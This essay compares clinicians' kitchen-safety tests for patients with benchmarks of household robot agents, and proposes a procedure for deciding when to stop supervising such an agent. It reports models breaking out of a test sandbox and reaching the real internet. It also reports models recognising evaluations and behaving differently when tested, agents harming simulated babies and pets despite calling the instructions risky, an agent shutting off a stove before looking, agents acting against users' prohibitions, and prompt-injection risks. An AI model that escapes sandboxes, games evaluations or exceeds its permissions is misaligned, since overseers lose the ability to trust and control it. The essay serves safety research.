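The test covered twelve VLM agents and eight VLAs. In a separate run, the VLM agents received the same images and instructions, but instead of acting, they answered yes or no to whether carrying out the instruction would pose a safety risk.

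### Judging the risk and going ahead

Ten of the twelve VLM agents called more than 87% of the hazardous instructions risky. When they controlled the arm, only two refused in more than 70% of episodes. Across all twelve, agents refused in 27% of episodes, failed in 35% and caused harm in 37%. The table shows five of the agents.

| Agent | Called the instruction risky | Refused safely | Failed | Caused harm | Completed the safe scenes |
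|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 72% | 2% | 26% | 75% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | 72% | 4% | 24% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 57% | 4% | 39% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96% | 13% | 24% | 63% | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 93% | 3% | 94% | 3% | 8% |

GPT-6 Luna has one of the widest gaps between answers and actions. It classified all but 4.4% of the instructions as risky, yet it caused harm in 63.4% of episodes. Even if every instruction it classified as safe led to harm, it still caused harm in at least 59% of episodes on instructions it classified as risky when asked. This resembles the pattern in brain-injured patients who can describe the right action but don't take it, though the cause may be quite different.

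Agents caused harm most often when they had to spot the hazard themselves. The harm rate was 50% in scenes where only the image showed the hazard and 25% where the original wording revealed it.

Chang and colleagues don't report whether the agents that judge risk best are also the safest, but rank correlations calculated from their published results for the twelve VLM agents allow a check. A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings match, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation is about −0.04 between judging instructions risky and causing harm, and about 0.23 between judging risk and refusing.

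Twelve agents are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The true value of the first could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.55. Ten of the agents scored between 87% and 99% on the questions, so small differences decide their order. Three agents caused little harm mainly because they could rarely do the tasks. Leaving them out changes the correlations to about −0.20 and 0.40. Both are in the direction one would hope for, but with nine agents they could easily be chance. A safer conclusion is that a high score on the questions doesn't show that an agent is safe, since Luna scored slightly higher than Fable and caused more than twice as much harm.

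### Does the question give the answer away?

Some of the gap may arise because asking whether an action is risky draws attention to risk, as a therapist's cue does in a kitchen test.

A cue seems to help the agents. When Chang and colleagues reminded them that the people, babies and animals in the images were living beings, refusals rose from 27.3% to 36.6% and harm fell from 37.4% to 30.4%. Having the agents write out their reasoning before acting made almost no difference.

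The question run also covered only hazardous instructions. An agent that answered "risky" every time would have scored 100%, so the figures measure sensitivity but not specificity. Qwen3-VL-235B called 93% of these instructions risky, but its accuracy was 49.5% when Choi and colleagues asked it about a mix of risky and safe actions. Their images may be harder, but the model may also be too quick to call things dangerous.

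A person can call an action risky without believing that nobody should do it. Many people would agree that a closed bottle of cleaner beside a fruit bowl is a risk and still put it there for a minute. This distinction can't excuse the harm in the scenes with knives and babies.

The gap also appears outside simulation. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) compared how often models refused typed requests with how often they refused when controlling a robot arm. For the six models they ran on a physical arm, the refusal rate fell from 72% in text to 19% in simulation and 18% in 612 trials on the real robot. GPT-6 Sol refused 76% of the typed requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused all of them, but neither refused in any of their 201 trials on the real robot.

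Missing information doesn't explain the drop. The models refused 172 of 210 requests involving a burner, a toaster or a brick when given a list of the objects in text, but refused none when given the same list while controlling the simulated arm. Agents don't always act less safely than they answer, though. Two Claude models agreed to every typed request for the task with a doll, the task that agents controlling an arm refused most often.

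A similar gap has appeared in computer security. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 often called an attack harmful when asked separately, but was no less likely to carry it out when told that the target was a real, unrelated person.

### When low harm means incompetence

Qwen3-VL-235B failed at the task in 94% of episodes, refused in 3% and caused harm in 3%. That harm rate was the lowest of the twelve, so a buyer who saw only that figure might choose it.

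The safe scenes call for the same kinds of action with nothing at risk, such as closing a microwave whose door has a clear path or putting a knife into an empty bowl. Qwen3-VL-235B completed three of its 36 attempts at them. This suggests that it often avoids harm because it can't complete the task, much as a patient who no longer cooks has no accidents at the stove. In the 17 hazardous episodes that it didn't fail, it refused nine times and caused harm eight times, so there is little reason to expect it to avoid harm if its movements improve.

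Safe scenes can also show whether an agent refuses too much, since one that refused everything would cause no harm but do no work. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon refused equally often in the hazardous scenes, but Argon completed 92% of the safe ones and Fable 75%. That makes Argon look more useful, although the difference is only six attempts out of 36. The completion rate alone doesn't show whether Fable refused the remaining tasks or tried and failed.

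A clumsy agent can cause more harm as it becomes more skilled, as happened with the VLAs. Chang and colleagues trained one of them, π0.5, on demonstrations of similar tasks that contained no hazards. The share of safe scenes it completed rose from 19% to 39%, and the share of hazardous episodes in which it caused harm rose from 19% to 35%. The same kind of training raised the harm rate from 2% to 14% for a second VLA and from 1% to 11% for a third.

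That training did not teach the models to decline. A VLA can decline only by staying still, and of the eight, only the original version of OpenVLA did so, in 4% of hazardous episodes. It also completed none of the safe scenes, so it may not have stayed still out of caution.

### What the agents overlook

Agents did worst on poisoning tasks, where they refused in only 7% of episodes and caused harm in 61%. In these tasks, the robot is asked to put a closed medicine bottle or a bottle of cleaner beside food, or within reach of a baby or a kitten. Placing the bottle has no immediate visible effect, and the agents named the harm in only 8% of these episodes, compared with 51% of the electrical ones.

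Poisoning accounts for 25 of the 91 scenes, so it has a large effect on the overall results. Claude Fable 5.2 caused harm in 75% of poisoning episodes and in none that involved heat, collisions or electricity. Of its 71 harmful episodes, 56 were poisonings. In the other categories combined, it caused harm in about 8% of episodes, compared with about 53% for GPT-6 Luna. A single overall rate therefore understates the difference between the two agents on burns, cuts and fires.

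"Harm" also covers less serious outcomes here than in the clinical studies, such as a closed bottle left near a loaf of bread, which hasn't injured anyone or damaged anything. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they check only whether the dangerous arrangement occurs, because the simulator has no heat, fire or breakage. A therapist who saw a patient leave tablets beside the bread would probably record a hazard rather than an incident. The result would still matter in a home with a toddler or someone with dementia, where a bottle could stay within reach for hours.

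To find out why agents caused harm, the researchers had a language model sort all 1,224 harmful episodes based on the short notes the agents wrote as they worked.

- Attention failure (49%): the notes neither mention the victim nor treat the source of danger as a hazard.
- Reasoning failure (26%): the notes mention one of them without recognising any danger, as in "set it just left of the baby".
- Alignment failure (16%): the agent sees a danger and goes ahead anyway.
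- Perception failure (9%): the agent misreads the scene, for example by taking a lit stove to be off.

The mix of failure types varied between agents. Attention failures made up 60% of Luna's harmful episodes, while alignment failures made up 68% of Fable's. In one alignment failure, Fable put medicine next to a baby while "staying clear of the baby". It had guarded against bumping the baby but overlooked the danger of the medicine.

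Three human annotators checked 100 of these labels, and their majority judgment matched 98 of them. The labels therefore describe the notes reliably, but the notes are limited evidence of what the agent noticed. The agent wrote each note after choosing its actions and kept it short, so a note that omits the cat doesn't prove that the agent missed the cat.

### Chores that have a safe way to finish

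Most housework requires care during the task, such as turning off the burner after frying an egg, rather than a choice between obeying and refusing. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this care in simulated chores where the agent's own actions create the hazards. Its scoring covers safety during the task, which a test of completion alone would miss. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the IS-Bench result for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which completed 81.3% of the chores but only 33.8% safely.

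Reasoning about safety made the agents in IS-Bench safer but less likely to finish their tasks. Lu and colleagues think the main obstacle is noticing the risk, which fits the attention failures in LBJ-Bench. In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that models were much better at recognising hazards in questions than at dealing with them in a simulated home.

The second part of CAPSafe uses longer tasks with more objects. Each of its 243 tasks, like boiling a potato or making breakfast, involves about 96 objects and 12 potential hazards, such as a metal spoon in the microwave or an ingredient past its date. The model writes a complete plan, which a text-based simulator then carries out. Since the model can't react to what happens, this falls somewhere between a question and a closed-loop test.

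Qwen3-32B was the most accurate model on single actions, but even with safety guidelines, worked examples and a chance to revise, it avoided every hazard in only about half of its plans, and about 31% were both safe and successful. Gemini-3-pro did best on plans, with 78% both safe and successful with the same help and 36% without safety advice.

In these results, Gemini-3-pro and the much smaller Qwen3-4B both had a safety rate of 37% without safety advice. But Gemini-3-pro completed 93% of the tasks and Qwen3-4B only 30%, so the smaller model probably avoided some hazards because it failed before reaching them.

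In 62% of the tasks where Gemini-3-pro's plan was unsafe, the hazard was in how the plan left the home, for example with an appliance on or a cupboard open. Because hazards like these differ in seriousness, Farag and colleagues grade every hazard from low to severe. Two language models assigned the grades, and human judges agreed with the order in 28 of 30 pairs. Even stronger models such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 triggered roughly 15% of the high-severity hazards.

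### Knowing when to step in

An agent in a home may also have to respond to events that nobody has explained to it. HomeLoop simulates a house with a robot, cameras, connected appliances and residents, and activates the agent with an alert or a message. A smoke alarm can mean that a pan is about to ignite, that it is already on fire, that a resident is cooking, or that the sensor is faulty. The agent should switch off the stove in the first two cases and leave it alone if someone is cooking. In the first case, it has 170 seconds before the pan ignites, which is plenty of time to check a camera.

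Six models attempted each of the 20 tasks twice. In 42 of the 122 failed episodes, the agent did something the task forbade, and in 16 it missed an intervention the task required. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, passed 12 tasks both times. But it switched off the stove about half a second after the alarm, before looking at any images, both when the pan was on fire and when a resident was cooking.

Gemma 4 31B had the opposite fault. It did nothing forbidden in the main runs, but across all its tests in that house it made only one of the 20 emergency calls it should have made.

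HomeLoop counts both faults as failures, although ElMallah and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences differ. An interrupted omelette is a nuisance, while an unreported fire can kill someone. A family would need to know how often an agent fails and which fault it has.

Astra also made different mistakes in different tests, so neither "cautious" nor "reckless" describes it well. In LBJ-Bench it often went ahead when it should have refused, and in HomeLoop it shut things off when it should have left them alone.

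The models had particular trouble when the signal to act was an ordinary event rather than an alarm. ElMallah and colleagues expected the agent to lock up after the resident left the house, but none of the six models did. On the EFPT, this would count as a problem with initiation. LBJ-Bench can't detect it because every task begins with an instruction.

*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a model can monitor a robot for danger. The model watches 438 videos in which a robot does something dangerous, and must raise the alarm at the right time. The best window runs from the first visible move towards danger until 0.2 seconds before the accident becomes unavoidable. GPT-5.1 raised the alarm in that window in 14% of the videos and too early in 38%. Claude Opus 4.1 flagged 94% of the videos at some point, but in 67% it did so too early. Both models date from 2025, so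 newer ones may do better.

The early alarms suggest that the monitor may have low specificity, but the benchmark can't measure this because every video contains a hazard. A family therefore can't learn from it how often such a monitor would stop a robot doing something safe, such as folding towels.

### Would a clinician trust these tests?

Software that reads the simulator's state directly avoids the problem of some assessors being stricter than others. In LBJ-Bench, the majority judgment of human annotators matched the software's on 98 of 100 episodes. A clinician would also want to know whether a repeat test gives the same result, but each VLM agent attempted each hazardous instruction only once, so it isn't clear how many results would change on a second try.

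HomeLoop provides some evidence on this, because 19 of its 20 tasks were identical in the two runs. The outcome was the same both times for 104 of the 120 combinations of model and task, a kappa of about 0.73. Astra's results never changed, but Claude Sonnet 5 passed six tasks on one run and failed them on the other. A family that saw only one of Sonnet's runs could misjudge its ability on nearly a third of the tasks.

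Wording also affects some agents much more than others. When new wording disguised the dangerous object in LBJ-Bench scenes, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra still refused 92% to 100% of the scenes they had refused in the original wording. GPT-6 Luna still refused only 36% of the scenes it had originally refused, and Kimi K3 only 17%.

Annotators also had difficulty labelling the videos in HomeSafe-Bench. Pu and colleagues report strong agreement overall, but the annotators disagreed enough about 238 of the 438 videos that the team had to label those again.

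The tests' lack of realism is a bigger weakness. Every hazard in LBJ-Bench is visible from the start, and 88% of the safe refusals came before the arm moved. The results therefore don't show how an agent would respond to a hazard that appeared partway through a task, such as a cat wandering in. HomeLoop's hazards do develop over time, but the simulation pauses while the model thinks. The typical real delay before a model intervened ranged from five seconds for Astra to 89 seconds for Qwen3.5-9B, and a real pan fire would keep burning during that time. The most reassuring evidence is from Sun and colleagues, whose simulated refusal rates closely matched those on the real arm, although the real trials used a doll instead of a baby.

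Testing an agent in only one home can also give misleading results. ElMallah and colleagues ran Gemma 4 31B in ten more simulated homes, where it passed 42.0% of 174 combinations of home and task, compared with the 60.3% predicted from its results in the main house. It switched off the stove while a resident was cooking in seven of the eight homes used for that task, a mistake it hadn't made in the main runs. A scripted program completed all 174 combinations, so none was impossible. Familiarity helps frail people in their own kitchens, but it can't explain Gemma's lower pass rate, because the main house was no more familiar to Gemma than the other ten.

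Simulators also limit which hazards researchers can test. Chang and colleagues had to leave out hygiene because their simulator can't show dirt. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier benchmark, SafeAgentBench, for similar gaps. They found that its hazardous kitchen tasks fall into a few simple types, with nothing on food safety or chemicals. Those two areas made up 16% and 12% of the safety knowledge they extracted from real-world documents.

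Chang and colleagues add that SafeAgentBench states the harm in the instruction, so an agent can refuse without looking at the room. That makes the danger more obvious than it would be in most homes. The percentages from Wu and colleagues describe the contents of safety documents, which may not mention hazards in proportion to the accidents those hazards cause. Falls caused much of the injury in the clinical studies, but a robot arm fixed to a table can't cause a fall by leaving a laundry basket on the stairs.

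Clinicians also check whether tests of related things agree. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four AI agent benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models in a similar order (Kendall's W was 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). The benchmarks weren't designed for household agents, and each covered different dangers, such as harmful requests from users or malicious instructions hidden in web pages. The disagreement may therefore mean that safety isn't a single trait. If so, a good record on one kind of hazard is weak evidence about another, as Fable's results on burns and poisoning also suggest.

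Douglas tracked patients after they went home and counted what went wrong. None of these studies did the equivalent for an agent, so we don't know whether a better score on any of their tests predicts fewer injuries or less damage in real homes. Several benchmarks take their hazards from real sources. Pu and colleagues used injury reports from American hospitals, and Chang and colleagues used housing guidance and insurance surveys. This makes the choice of hazards more sensible, but it can't show that an agent that avoids them in a simulator will avoid them in a home. Farag and colleagues state that CAPSafe does not certify that an agent is ready for use.

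## Where does the comparison between a patient and a household agent fail?

A therapist who watches a patient make tea relies on what she knows about people. She assumes that someone who notices a boiling kettle will also notice a boiling pan, and that the patient, barring illness, will be much the same next month. Nobody can safely assume either about a household agent, so a single test result is weaker evidence about an agent than about a patient. Researchers can partly make up for this by testing an agent in ways they could never test a patient.

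### How much one task shows about another

A therapist can learn a lot from a few tasks because people's abilities tend to be correlated. The correlation is loose even in people, as the Australian study of cooking after a brain injury showed, and it seems looser in AI models. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a question that looks almost the same. A good average score can hide such errors.

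In LBJ-Bench, the twelve agents refused in 55% of electrical episodes, such as being asked to put the tip of a tool into a socket, but in only 7% of poisoning episodes. An adult might forget to put medicine away, but one who knew to keep a screwdriver out of a socket would normally also see the danger in placing medicine next to a baby on request.

Researchers can't yet predict where an agent's gaps will be. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) examines an artificial two-part task because we rarely know the intermediate steps a model has to work out in a large system. Even in this task, the network's uneven grasp of the first part explained only some of its failures on the second. A bigger model or more thinking time may not help. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) cites research in which larger models did worse on certain benchmarks, and other work in which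 accuracy fell as models took more steps.

Success on a short task may also be weak evidence of success on a long one. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) discusses an observation by Toby Ord that AI results on software tasks fit a constant risk of failure per unit of time. If that holds exactly, a model that completes half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours will reach a 99% success rate only on tasks that take about 14 minutes or less. The same paper finds that people's chances of success fall off less steeply on long tasks. Nobody has shown that housework follows this pattern, but the possibility is a reason not to infer from an agent's success at making tea that it can cook a roast dinner unsupervised.

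### Who has to prove what

The law presumes that an adult can make her own decisions, so anyone who wants to overrule a patient about using her stove has to justify it. An agent has no such protection. Its owner can supervise it for any reason, and a company that wants people to let it work unsupervised in the kitchen has to provide evidence that it is safe.

This makes a doubtful result easier to act on. A restriction can take away Mrs Bell's independence, whereas supervising an agent mostly takes somebody's time. But if a man can't cook and nobody is free to watch his robot, requiring supervision could put him in a nursing home. His loss should count in the decision, even though the robot has no right to cook.

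Some people may object that the agent could also lose something by being supervised. The *System Card* (2026) for Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a welfare assessment. When the model chose between measures for its own welfare, it most often favoured information, such as hearing about harmful mistakes. An owner could provide that while still supervising the agent.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is an example of a maker carrying the burden of proof. It argues claim by claim that catastrophic harm from the company's models is unlikely, so critics can challenge each claim separately. One claim is that the models probably don't have strong hidden capabilities. But the report isn't about household agents. Anthropic also benefits if readers accept its argument, whereas a therapist usually has no such stake in whether a patient passes.

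### The same fault in many homes

Suppose each of 10,000 patients has a 1% chance of leaving the gas on this month. About 100 will, on different days and for different reasons. Now suppose 10,000 homes use the same agent, and there is a 1% chance that its latest version leaves the gas on whenever the doorbell rings. The expected number of affected homes is still 100, but the actual number will be either zero or nearly 10,000. A fire service that can handle 100 such homes in a month may not be able to handle nearly 10,000.

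Shared software also makes an agent easier to judge, because a fault in one copy is probably present in every copy. We can learn almost nothing about Mrs Bell's neighbour from her kitchen test. But testing 100 copies of an agent is like testing one patient 100 times. It gives a better estimate for that agent and no information about other agents.

Buying a different brand may not avoid the fault. The twelve agents in LBJ-Bench came from eight developers, and their combined refusal rate on poisoning was so low that at most one could have refused more than half the time. Two products can even contain the same model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products differ only in their safeguards.

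### When the software changes

A patient can change overnight, for example after a stroke, but a household agent can be replaced with a new version every few months. Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, 2026, ten weeks after the system card for Fable 5.1.

An update can make some behaviour better and some worse. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task, but less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. After an improvement that large, a test of the older model would have been a poor guide to the newer one.

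The owner may not know which model is acting. According to Pogorelec, when Fable blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead. Such requests will be rare in a kitchen, but a test result for "Fable" may not describe everything the product does.

An update to a household agent has a date and a version number, so testers know when to test the agent again. Clinicians may not know when to retest a patient, because a small stroke may go unnoticed for weeks.

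### Tests that no patient could take

A patient who repeats a kitchen test may remember the last one, but researchers can reset an agent so that it has no memory of the test. They can also keep the scene identical except for one detail, such as whether a cat is beside the microwave.

Researchers can also check the assessor of a household agent more thoroughly than they can check a therapist, whose judgement nobody could test by arranging dozens of accidents. Chang and colleagues first left the robot idle in all 103 scenes, and their software recorded no harm. They then forced every scene into the state that the instruction asked for, and the software recorded harm in all 91 hazardous scenes and none of the 12 safe ones.

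Rare failures are also easier to look for in agents. Ruling out a rate of one dangerous lapse per 1,000 meals takes about 3,000 meals without one. A patient would need nearly three years to cook that many, while simulated agents could cook them all at once. Agents can also leave far more complete records than patients. After four incidents in which its models reached the real internet during tests, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts for similar cases.

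More simulated tests reduce random error, but they can't correct errors caused by an unrealistic simulator. Suppose an agent burns one simulated pan in 1,000 but one real pan in 50, because real steam clouds its camera. Another million simulated meals would give a more precise estimate of the simulated rate, but the real rate would still be 20 times higher.

### Behaviour under observation

Patients may behave differently because somebody is studying them, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) found 19 studies designed to measure it. One randomised trial, *The Hawthorne Effect*, compared intensive with minimal follow-up in people with mild to moderate dementia. It found a small effect, which may have come from practice at the memory test rather than observation.

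Larger differences appear in how people walk. *Wearables Reveal a Gap Between Gait Performance in the Lab* describes 150 older people with a history of falls who wore a motion sensor for a week. They walked faster and more regularly in the laboratory than they typically did in daily life. Their laboratory results were closer to daily life when they did a second task while walking, so part of the difference may come from distraction at home rather than an observer's presence in the laboratory. In kitchen tests, people often do worse than they would at home because the cupboards are unfamiliar. A therapist therefore can't correct for the setting by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

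A patient normally knows that she is taking a test, but an agent has to work it out, and recent models are good at this. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed-source families. Models in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) indicated that they were in a test 15% to 55% of the time, even when told that they were talking to real users.

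Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. As Pogorelec reports, Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The figures depend heavily on what counts as suspicion:

- 96% in the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which counts cases where a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment test.
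- 43% in Anthropic's own audit, which counts transcripts where signals inside the model suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%.

The second figure matters more for safety, but it doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for not estimating this.

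Evidence on whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested is mixed. A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task that tempts a model to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. Both results could be right, since peralice told the models about the test, while Knecht and colleagues studied models that raised the idea themselves.

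An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real home as a test, which a patient is very unlikely to do. In Anthropic's four incidents, the testers told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet. An agent that wrongly believes a stove is simulated may have less reason to be careful with it.

Agents are therefore harder to observe than patients, but researchers can adjust a model's internal activity, a tool that therapists lack. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then used such adjustments to make it behave during a test as it did with real users.

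### Instructions from other people

An agent may take instructions from a visitor, a child or a web page, and those instructions could lead it to do something dangerous, such as putting a knife on a baby. A patient may fall for a telephone scam, but a therapist doesn't normally have to ask whether a stranger could persuade the patient to do something like that.

Rewording requests to hide the dangerous object made only a small difference in LBJ-Bench. Agents caused harm in 40.5% of episodes with the new wording, compared with 37.5% with the original. But Chang and colleagues tested only short rewrites, not the long stories or repeated attempts that a determined attacker might use.

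Resisting one kind of deception doesn't guarantee resistance to another. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on an outside test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a recipe page. Yet it accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. In a home, a visitor might say that the owner has agreed to let him use the oven.

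Attackers also make average results misleading. If one wording in 1,000 gets past an agent, a family may not come across it for years. An attacker who tries 3,000 different wordings on their own copy has about a 95% chance of finding one, and can then use it in every home with the same agent.

### What carries over

A critic could argue that these differences make clinical tests worse than useless for agents. A patient's score of 0 on the EFPT can be interpreted because researchers have given the test to healthy people and to people who have had strokes. An agent that makes oatmeal without help gets the same 0, but nobody knows what else it can do. A family may still read the score as they would a grandmother's and stop supervising the agent. The problem is worse if, as *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) warns, a model looks safer partly because it recognises the test.

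That is a good argument against giving robots the EFPT and using the clinical cut-offs, but a much weaker one against borrowing the way clinicians check their tests. To find out how many patients who passed the CPT later came to harm, Douglas needed a definition of harm, a score from before the patients went home, and six months of telephone calls, but no theory of the mind. Researchers could follow the same steps with an agent, however strange its pattern of abilities.

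The main difficulty is time, because six months of follow-up is longer than the gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Observing many homes at once could make up for some of this. Douglas's patients provided roughly 8,000 days of follow-up, which 10,000 homes would provide in less than a day. Developers could then count common accidents before the next update, but they could not detect harm that builds up slowly, such as a resident losing the ability to cook because the robot always does it.

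## How could people decide when to stop supervising a household agent?

A family could decide one task at a time, using records of the robot's supervised work in the family's home and of the same software's work in many other homes. In 2026, the company that makes the robot mostly decides what it does without supervision, based on the company's own tests.

### What home robots do alone in 2026

NEO is a humanoid robot that the California company 1X sells for $20,000. *NEO Home Robot*, the launch announcement (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), lists tasks it does by itself from the first day, such as opening doors for guests, fetching items and turning off the lights at night. For chores NEO hasn't learned, the owner can book a time for a 1X employee to guide it remotely. 1X's product page, *NEO*, gives laundry as an example.

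Outsiders can't easily tell how much work falls on each side of that line. OODA Loop, a technology news site, notes that 1X has not specified which functions will work without human help at launch. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that NEO did nothing autonomously in a demonstration for The Wall Street Journal. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said that NEO would do most household jobs by itself when it shipped. He also said that it can't pick up anything hot, sharp or very heavy, which rules out most cooking.

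A robot can also do good work without acting autonomously. *Would You Hire a Humanoid Robot to Clean Your Home?* (De La Cruz, 2026) describes a woman in San Francisco who tried a humanoid cleaner that Tau Robotics offers at $30 an hour. She said it did a solid job, but a person was controlling it remotely. Her experience is evidence about the robot's hands and its operator's skill, but not about what the robot would do alone.

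Some robots now need much less help. In November 2025, Crowe had yet to see a humanoid complete a household chore from start to finish (*Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*). Ten months later, the California company Figure reported that its robots had completed 56% of trials of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that a trial counted as completed only if the robot finished the whole task.

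On December 4, 2026, the American company Sunday published results for its robot Memo from the homes of 20 families who had joined a waiting list. Over several weeks, Memo folded 1,860 pieces of laundry in 121 sessions and worked without remote control 99.8% of the time, according to the Chinese news report *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026).

That is impressive, but a share of time is a poor guide to how much supervision a robot needs, because a few seconds of help can prevent an accident. If the sessions averaged an hour, the other 0.2% would be about 15 minutes. Since the average intervention lasted under three minutes, a person must then have stepped in at least five times. That hardly matters for laundry, but if the robot were working at a stove, a family would want to know what would have happened each time without the intervention.

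### Who decides now, and on what evidence

The maker chooses which functions run without a human, and the owner chooses when and where the robot works. NEO's owners, for example, can mark "no go" zones that it will never enter, according to The Robot Report.

The evidence comes mostly from the robots' makers. Before the trial in families' homes, Sunday tested Memo in other homes new to the robot, where it succeeded at about 99% of nearly 800 folds. humanoid.guide, a website that reviews such robots, praises the company for stating the scope of the test and publishing error bars, but notes that Sunday chose the homes and the type of task and measured the results itself.

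The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, an international safety standard for personal care robots, requires the maker to identify hazards, including wrong decisions by the robot, and to assess and reduce the risks. The maker should first try to design each hazard out, then add protective devices, and finally warn the user about any remaining risks. But the standard doesn't specify how many supervised meals a robot must cook before it may use a stove alone.

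1X's published safety specifications for its NEO robot are mostly about the robot's body. NEO has a soft covering, no joints that can pinch a finger, and a score below 250 on the head injury criterion, a measure of how badly a blow could hurt someone's head. These features matter if NEO bumps into a toddler, but they don't show whether it would leave a burner on.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels to describe what an agent may do alone, each defined by the user's role. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so a maker can keep a very capable agent at a low level of autonomy. They write about AI agents in general, and the stove examples below are invented.

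| Level | User's role | At the stove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs each step |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the robot share the planning and the cooking |
| 3 | Consultant | The robot leads, but asks for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The robot asks only at risky points, such as lighting a burner |
| 5 | Observer | The user can watch and stop the robot, but it doesn't ask |

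They also propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its abilities and setting. To measure autonomy, they suggest finding the least user involvement an agent needs to reach a chosen accuracy on a benchmark. This resembles scoring a patient by the help she needs. Accuracy isn't enough in a kitchen, though, because a robot can cook every meal correctly and still leave the gas on.

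### A procedure based on the clinical record

The more detailed procedure below is an inference from how therapists test people and where their tests have failed. It is not an established method and would need its own trial.

Permission would cover one task in one home, with named equipment, a named software version and a stated degree of oversight. Someone can test a permission such as "may reheat soup on the induction hob while Mr Doyle is awake", whereas "safe in the kitchen" is too broad to test.

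Where possible, the family should enforce the limits with something other than the robot's instructions. Li and colleagues, in their review of agent benchmarks, describe real incidents in which software shortened an agent's working memory to save space and lost a safety instruction such as "confirm before acting". The agents then took destructive actions that their users had forbidden. The review also cites a study in which refusal rates shifted by 30% to 70% when agents worked with very long texts. If a robot mustn't use the stove at night, a wall switch that it can't reach is more dependable than an instruction in its settings. Testers should also watch the robot at the end of a long day's work, not only after a restart.

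Next, the tester would show the agent pictures of the actual kitchen, some safe and some hazardous, and ask what it should do. The tester would use the answers only to screen agents out. An agent that misses obvious dangers, or calls everything dangerous, wouldn't go on to supervised cooking. This would sometimes hold back an agent that acts more safely than it answers, but the only harm would be a delay.

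A good answer to a safety question would qualify a household agent only for a supervised trial. Chang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra labeled closing a microwave with a cat in the way as risky, but hit the cat with the door when it controlled the robot arm.

In the supervised sessions, the supervisor would record every intervention and score its strength using cue levels adapted from the EFPT, the highest being taking over the robot's arm. The supervisor also has to avoid helping by accident, for instance by moving a tea towel before the robot reaches the stove. Some sessions should include staged problems, such as a ringing phone or a tissue box near the burner, because months of ordinary meals may pass without any.

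Safety would have its own score, set by the least safe moment of the session. A robot that burns the soup but turns the burner off would get a failing score for cooking and a passing score for safety. The family should keep supervising a robot that leaves the burner on, even if the soup is good.

Before the trial, the family and the maker would agree on the highest acceptable rate of dangerous lapses. The results could then fall into one of three bands:

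- Even the lowest rate that reasonably fits the data is above the limit. The robot can't do the task alone until someone changes the robot or the kitchen.
- Even the highest rate that reasonably fits is below the limit. The family can reduce supervision by one grade, for example from watching to being on call.
- The limit lies somewhere between the two. Supervision continues, and so does the counting.

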